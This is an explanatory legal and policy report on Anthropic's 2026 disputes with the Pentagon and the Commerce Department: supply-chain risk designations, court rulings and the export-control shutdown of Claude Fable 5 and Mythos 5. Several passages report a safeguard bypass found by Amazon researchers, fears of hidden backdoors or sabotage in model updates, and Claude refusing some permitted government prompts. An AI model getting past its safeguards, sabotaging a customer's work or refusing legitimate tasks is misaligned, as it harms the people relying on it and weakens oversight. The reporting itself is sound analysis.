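| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Contracts it can reach | Those for the Pentagon's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
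| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |

According to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), a supplier excluded under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in a trial court in California. Neither court had much to guide it, and Lawfare knew of only one earlier public use of either statute.

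### An injunction in California, no stay in Washington

Judge Rita Lin held a hearing in the California case on 24 March. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's lawyers said Anthropic was designated because it tried to restrict the military, not because of its public opposition. They also argued that the company could, in theory, update Claude in a way that endangered national security.

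Two days later Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It blocked Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic and the section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could appeal. The government appealed on 2 April but never sought an emergency stay. Three weeks later it asked to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, because the two cases overlapped, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

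By contrast, on 8 April D.C. Circuit judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. They compared the harm to each side and left open whether the designation was lawful, which they said raised "novel and difficult questions". They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover, even if it won. But they considered those losses mainly financial and "relatively contained", and thought a stay would force the military to keep an unwanted AI supplier during a war.

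The judges probably overstated how a stay would affect the military. Lin's injunction had left the Pentagon free to drop Claude, and a stay could have done the same. The judges' concern is more convincing for subcontractors, because the Pentagon later argued in California that its ordinary purchasing powers did not adequately address the risk when Anthropic supplied part of another company's product.

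Anthropic's public statements also weakened its request. On 5 March Amodei had told customers that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected, and the court cited this as evidence that the harm was limited. A company in this position has to reassure its customers while also convincing judges that the designation does serious damage.

### Judge Lin's decision for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin decided the California case without a trial, finding that the two sides did not dispute any material fact. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The government won on a separation-of-powers claim and on claims against agencies that had taken no part or had taken only interim steps.

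The Pentagon's whole case for the section 3252 designation rested on a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not interfere with a model in use, and the government did not rebut it. Once the Pentagon installs a version of Claude, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see the military's prompts. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it. The two disputed restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

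The government then stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It argued instead that a future model might contain flaws that testing would miss, because nobody fully understands how these models work internally. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides whether to install a new model, and that the same concern applies to every AI developer. By the government's own account, Anthropic differed from other developers only in a lack of trust.

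She held that a lack of trust was not enough to justify the designation. Section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage and malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon's file did not show that anyone had considered a less intrusive measure, and Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though he had never withdrawn the order.

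Lin also found that, before acting, the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond. The company could easily have corrected the mistake about backdoors. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That court required advance notice because the government had not shown any particular need for urgency.

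Her most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Even then, the government can win if it proves it would have done the same without the speech.

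Lin found evidence of motive in what officials wrote. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. Before the dispute became public, no document had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had bought Claude with the two restrictions in place and given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

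Officials' later conduct did not suggest much fear of sabotage either. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin allowed, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude.

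### The D.C. Circuit's decision for the Pentagon

In the meantime, Hegseth had reconsidered the FASCSA designation at Anthropic's request and kept it. Anthropic had then filed a second petition. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in Washington on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. On 25 September they upheld the designation, with Katsas writing for the majority and Henderson dissenting.

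The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which is critical of the decision, describes the majority's reasoning in detail in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to alter a model already in use, but thought it sufficient that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. It also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to do for the government and to Anthropic's misgivings about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy.

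Anthropic argued that FASCSA requires malice because the phrase "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of the same kind. The majority disagreed, holding that a supplier could manipulate a product without meaning harm. It added that Lin had ruled on a statute with different wording. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the majority's conclusion that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility.

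The majority has a point about future models, because a model can be trained to refuse requests regardless of what the contract allows. A supplier in open dispute with its customer has an obvious motive to add such refusals, and the customer might not discover them until it needs the model.

The past refusals are weaker evidence. The government's main example in California was from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the Pentagon used a separate version built for national security work. Lin found that Anthropic cannot change an installed model remotely and that the Pentagon tests each replacement, which also casts doubt on the point about updates.

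Henderson thought the majority had stretched the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that she read FASCSA as a law about suppliers that might sabotage a product, take data from it or otherwise manipulate it. Its history, she wrote, concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. On this view, openness matters a great deal because a customer that knows its supplier's conditions can reject them and buy elsewhere, but can't protect itself that way from a hidden defect. Frazier (2026) similarly complains in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

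The majority's reading could cover a great many suppliers, because almost any software company can change its product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk by warning that it would cut off a government that didn't pay its bills. The government has to show that designation is the only reasonable option, which should exclude such cases. But the majority quickly dismissed Anthropic's challenge on that point, so the requirement may not restrain a future secretary much.

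A presidential memo in June arguably provided a less intrusive option. It required all suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. This dealt with much of the danger that Michael had described without excluding any supplier. The Pentagon could reply that such a rule helps only if it can detect violations.

### Where the two courts conflict

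The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because section 3252 requires an "adversary" and FASCSA does not, but their findings on why the government acted conflict. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive. The D.C. Circuit's majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations.

The best evidence for the majority is Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused. Hegseth's threats all depended on whether Anthropic accepted the contract terms. They included keeping the company away from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies.

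Lin gave two answers. By 24 February the dispute had been in the news for weeks, so the ultimatum could have been a response to publicity. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed, which she took as a concession that signing would not have protected the company. The second answer is less convincing, since Hegseth had offered Anthropic that protection if it signed. The lawyers were defending his decision months later and may have given reasons he never had.

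Even so, "no causal connection" is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as one reason for the designation. The speech probably contributed, but Hegseth would probably have designated the company even if it had refused in private. If so, the government could have a defence to the retaliation claim, but not for the reason the majority gave.

Lin and the majority also disagree about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Lin saw no emergency that justified skipping notice. The majority excused the lack of notice because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and noted that the company was able to respond afterwards. The war made the military's AI supply more important, but the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so it is unclear why it could not have spent a few days hearing Anthropic's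 side.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had let the Pentagon act without any process beforehand and had ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

Requests for the full court to rehear a case rarely succeed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has a better chance than most because one judge dissented and a court in California reached the opposite result. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings that favored the executive. The government's claim that the case lacks wider importance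 is not very persuasive, since the majority's definition would apply to any company that sells updatable software to a federal agency. On 20 November the request was still pending, and the FASCSA designation remained in force.

### What the lawsuits stopped

The California case stopped the dispute from spreading across the government. In the week after Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies cut off Claude or started to. The nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Lin's injunction removed the legal basis for these measures within about a month.

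Relations then improved quickly, though the injunction was probably not the only reason. In April, Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity, and agencies wanted it. According to news reports cited in Lin's August decision, NASA and the NSA had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so part of the department was apparently using an Anthropic model while the department's designation was in force. The D.C. Circuit's majority did not think this undermined the designation, because it regarded the government's continued work with the company as limited.

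Neither lawsuit could make the Pentagon keep Anthropic as a supplier. On 5 March the department gave its staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Anthropic had very little Pentagon business left by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled.

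The litigation still protected Anthropic's wider business. After Lin blocked Hegseth's order to contractors, the Pentagon could threaten the company with little more than the loss of defence work.

Many outsiders supported Anthropic, including 149 former judges, retired military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The docket in Washington lists only Thayer's brief for the other side. Anthropic's supporters made little difference to the majority there, but their involvement shows that people at competing companies thought the precedent could threaten them too.

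### What the designation cost Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers linked to the Pentagon, reducing its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a stake in the case, and its forecast assumed a total ban, which Lin soon blocked.

The losses Anthropic documented were much smaller. The Pentagon cancelled a contract worth up to $200 million. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and investors raised similar concerns. Some of these customers may have bought less or delayed a purchase without saying why, so the documented losses are probably only part of the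 total.

The government pointed to news reports from April and June about Anthropic's growing revenue. Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Her reasoning holds for the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, both of which she had suspended, but it is weaker for the FASCSA designation, which remained in force throughout those months. Anthropic grew anyway, so that designation alone does not seem to have crippled it. The company might have grown faster without the designation, but revenue figures can't show by how much.

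### What contractors had to do

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement meant that contractors could not do any business with Anthropic and still work for the military. Several law firms advised clients to reconsider their relationship with the company. Trade associations told the California court that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze, and that some had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon work.

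The remaining duties under FASCSA are narrower and apply where a contract includes two standard clauses of the federal purchasing rules, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that a contractor or subcontractor may then have to identify any direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products in its government work and report it to the government. If the Pentagon directs it to, it must also stop using them to perform the contract. Writing weapons software with Claude is an obvious example of such use. It is less clear whether the clauses cover a firm that uses Claude only in its personnel office, and the answer may vary by contract.

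Many contractors may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to trace every use of it, especially when it is built into software they buy. They also have reason to worry about losing Pentagon business. Lin noted that the department could have enforced Hegseth's order by not awarding new contracts to companies that kept working with Anthropic. A contractor might never find out that it lost a bid for that reason.

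## The June 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, while both of Anthropic's cases over the Pentagon's designations were still open, the Commerce Department ordered the company not to give foreign nationals its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. By that night, no customer anywhere could use either model. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's safeguards and made promises about future releases.

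### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

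Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the matter reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier developer's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

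Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It stood to lose from a shutdown, so it is unlikely that Jassy was trying to cause one.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Anthropic let the deadline pass. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. The software developer Willison (2026), who was checking access with a script, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 p.m.

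Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan found both models still offline on the evening of 18 June, so some websites are wrong to date their return to that day. The mistake may have arisen because the controls lasted 18 days. Lutnick eased the controls in two further letters.

| Letter | What it did | Who could then use the models |
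|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access | No customers, because Anthropic shut both models down |
| 26 June | Dropped the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own | More than 100 organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Dropped the requirement for both models | The general public, for Fable 5, from 1 July |

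The figure of more than 100 comes from a Reuters report relayed by The State of AI.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut everyone out

Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter expressly covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Only citizens and permanent residents were exempt, but on a literal reading Anthropic needed a licence even to serve an American logging in from Paris, because France was a destination.

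Blocking users by country, as Anthropic already did for foreign adversaries, would not have been enough, because a foreign student in Boston connects from an American address, and neither an email address nor a payment card proves citizenship. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic had described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Collecting identity documents from even a small fraction of them would have taken much longer than one evening, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties.

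The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was a practical problem for both sides because some of the people best able to repair the safeguards could no longer work with the model. The letter of 26 June removed that obstacle for Mythos 5. It also meant that the approved organisations did not have to separate their American and foreign staff.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter that relied on two provisions. The law firm Mayer Brown analyzes both in an article on Mondaq.

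Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section doesn't list target countries, which suits a worldwide order. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

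The difficulty with this ground is that section 4817 requires the department to follow an interagency and public-notice process before it identifies a technology as emerging. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that is-informed letters do not need such a review (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it does not settle what section 4817 requires. The government could argue that the power to impose interim controls would be nearly useless in an emergency if the department had to complete the full process first.

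Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations avoids that problem because it allows BIS to act by letter. BIS may require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach "military-intelligence" users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give the fear some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

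The government's best defence of the wider restriction is that spies can conceal who they are. A Chinese intelligence officer who could not open an account in Beijing might use one in Germany, which a ban limited to a few countries would not cover. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything military intelligence might want, and Congress and BIS would then have had little reason to tie the provision to particular countries.

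Section 4817 can apply worldwide but requires the government to follow a process, while section 744.22 allows quick action but covers only a short list of countries. A court might not let the government combine the speed of section 744.22 with the scope of section 4817.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Neither provision helps the government unless Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses Claude. The user sends a prompt to a data centre, where the model runs, and receives only the answer, not the weights, the source code or a copy of the program.

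BIS has usually treated remote use of software as a service and not controlled it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it said that such use is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. On that view, a person who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer without learning anything about how the model is built.

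In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use from abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reads this as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. The bill is useful evidence for that reading but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

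Commerce could argue that access to a model releases part of the technology because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers distil its models. The Harvard essay responds with the example of object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat is probably not a release of technology just because it can be used for distillation.

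Rozenshtein also suggests that the controlled technology could be the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items, which arguably includes working instructions for a cyberattack. This is the government's most promising argument because the user does receive the answer. However, it supports controlling only dangerous answers, while Lutnick's letter covered every answer from either model, including a recipe or a translation. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The letter also named the models as the controlled items and did not mention their outputs.

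The weights are much easier to bring under export law, and the Biden administration had tried to do so. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted chips and added the weights of certain models to the control list. Sending those weights abroad, or giving them to a foreign employee in California, would have been an export. The rule would not have affected an ordinary foreign customer, because a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers.

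President Trump's administration withdrew that control in May 2025 along with the rest of the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation". In June 2026 it imposed a much broader restriction on one company. The letter named two models, covered use as well as possession, and, unlike the published rule, gave no technical threshold by which OpenAI or Google could tell whether their own models might be restricted next. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could fix the lack of a threshold by publishing a temporary classification for models with particular capabilities.

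The courts have not settled these questions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech, but Rozenshtein called the authority plausible. The argument looks reasonable for weights, arguable for some outputs, and weak for all use by all foreigners, which is the application that shut the models down.

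### How serious was the bypass?

The administration made its case mainly through statements to the press. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after officials had asked it to fix or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

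Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, that the bypass was narrow. The company said the bypass had exposed a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It wrote that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

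Anthropic later said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The Kimi result is especially awkward for the government because Lutnick's stated fear was that Chinese military intelligence would use Fable 5, and on this evidence it could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

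Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to find the bypass harmless, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

A better argument for the government than these particular vulnerabilities was that any bypass showed that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic had also said that perfect protection was probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An official who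 read that could reasonably question whether the public should have the model at all.

Anthropic responds that it sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, leaving a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who bypasses a classifier may therefore reach only material within that margin, and Anthropic says this is what happened here. A successful bypass shows that the outer boundary can fail, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone could reach the dangerous material. The argument is sound if Anthropic has drawn the boundaries correctly, which an outsider could check only by testing the model.

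CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, did test it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, not a phone call, and named CAISI as the office responsible for such assessments. If Anthropic describes CAISI's view accurately, it is hard to see how that evaluation supported an immediate worldwide ban, unless CAISI changed its mind after further testing.

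The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was never open to the public. Earlier disagreements over who could use Anthropic's models explain this better. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that would get access to an earlier Mythos model. After the administration approved the list, Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Other reports identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which denied any such links.

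The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's warning therefore probably determined the timing of an action that some officials already wanted. Outsiders can judge the warning much better than the suspicions about Chinese access, for which the government has published no evidence.

Some observers saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth celebrated it online, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. An official gave Axios another explanation, that no other model had yet passed the level set by Mythos. The quick settlement also counts against the punishment theory, since officials who wanted to punish the company could have kept the models offline for much longer. Hostility may still have made officials less willing to accept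 Anthropic's assurances on that first Friday.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The letter of 30 June records three commitments, listed by DW. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own post is more specific:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Users pay for this with more false alarms during ordinary programming, when Fable 5 hands their request to the older Opus 4.8.
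- Government testers will get early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff.
- The company will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and provide its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government a "significant compute allocation", of unstated size.
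- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first of these. If both sides had accepted such a scale in May, Anthropic could have given officials an agreed measure of severity on 12 June rather than only its own word.

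The company gave up little by making most of these promises, since it had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and its executives had publicly called for rules of this kind. The administration gained much more from them, because it got a say in future releases without having to pass a law. Clayton and colleagues would expect a powerful state to demand such promises.

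Commerce also kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the text quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's promise to work together on protocols is so general that the company cannot easily know what would breach it.

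On the day Commerce dropped the licence requirement altogether, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5 back, even though it no longer needed permission.

The published terms hardly mention foreigners. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals, and Fable 5 went back on sale around the world. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that BIS had re-evaluated the risk of diversion. But if nationality had been the real problem, the solution would presumably have included some check on it. More likely, officials wanted the models offline until Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, and they used export law because it was the quickest tool they had.

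### Why Anthropic did not sue

Anthropic sued the Pentagon ten days after Hegseth announced the company's designation, but it obeyed the Commerce Department's order within five hours of receiving the letter and never challenged the order in court. The company had not simply become more compliant. It had refused the same demand when it was made informally earlier that day, and gave way when the demand became an order with criminal penalties.

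Delay hurt Anthropic more in June than it had during the Pentagon dispute, when the company could go on selling Claude to everyone else while the judges considered the case. Now its two best models were earning nothing, and competitors could use each week to catch up. An injunction in California had taken effect 24 days after Anthropic sued, so even a successful new lawsuit on the same timetable would have taken longer than the 18 days of negotiation. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and investors would not have welcomed a third legal fight with the government.

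The subject of this dispute also made it easier to settle. Anthropic could not satisfy the Pentagon without allowing a use of Claude that it considered wrong. Commerce wanted a safer product, and Anthropic could train a classifier in two weeks without giving up any principle. Anthropic had always accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process, but it objected that this order had come without one.

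The administration had its own reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry, and the shutdown had taken a useful tool away from the people who defend computer networks. Sacks wrote that the issue "should be easily resolved". Anthropic's choice of negotiator may have helped. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, led the talks while Amodei stayed in the background. People close to them told The State of AI that this had calmed tensions. Lutnick addressed both of his later letters to Brown.

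Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order and arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Anthropic did not join the lawsuit and, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*, referred reporters to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. The lawsuit put some legal pressure on Commerce without harming Anthropic's negotiations. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, removing the harm that Legion wanted the court to stop, which makes a ruling on the main legal question less likely.

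### The reaction abroad

Foreign governments had no part in the dispute, but their citizens lost access too. G7 leaders met in Évian, France, days after the shutdown. French President Emmanuel Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He warned that American AI firms could lose value if they turned off access like a light switch, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026).

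Macron's warning was a commercial version of the argument that overusing a chokepoint destroys it. A foreign bank or hospital that builds its systems around Claude needs to know that Claude will still be available next month. If it has to keep a second supplier ready in case Washington intervenes, it will pay less for the first. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the shutdown strengthened Europe's need for technological sovereignty. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the shutdown a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

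Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thought this reaction went too far. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that nobody should read the order, whether justified or disproportionate, as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts mostly support him on intent. Lutnick's letter concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, Americans lost the models too, and the government restored public access in under three weeks.

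Allies still had good reason to worry, because they had learned that an American official could cut them off with a private letter, without consulting them and for reasons unrelated to them. The order in which access was restored was also worrying. On 17 June Macron was exploring a plan to give Europeans access through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Nine days later Washington approved a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5, but Anthropic described those it could serve as American organisations. International members of Glasswing were still waiting for access when Commerce lifted the controls.

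In France, Jordan Bardella, of the far-right National Rally, wanted more support for Mistral, the leading French developer, which would at least give Europe a supplier outside Washington's direct control. Bruno Retailleau, of the conservative Republicans, told Amodei that he was welcome in Paris. The invitation could not have helped Anthropic in June, because moving Fable 5 to France would have meant sending its weights abroad, which is plainly an export and needed a licence under Lutnick's letter.

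## Government review of US models before release

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary process for officials to examine new models before launch. President Trump signed it ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, but its third section concerns frontier developers. Within a month of the signing, OpenAI was holding back a model at officials' request.

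### What the order provides

Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework for review with developers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had the leading roles. The review works roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold on the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the head of CISA and two White House advisers.
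2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets.
3. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, who get the model before everyone else. The aim is to protect critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company could, for example, use the model to find and fix holes in its own software before criminals can use the same model to look for them.

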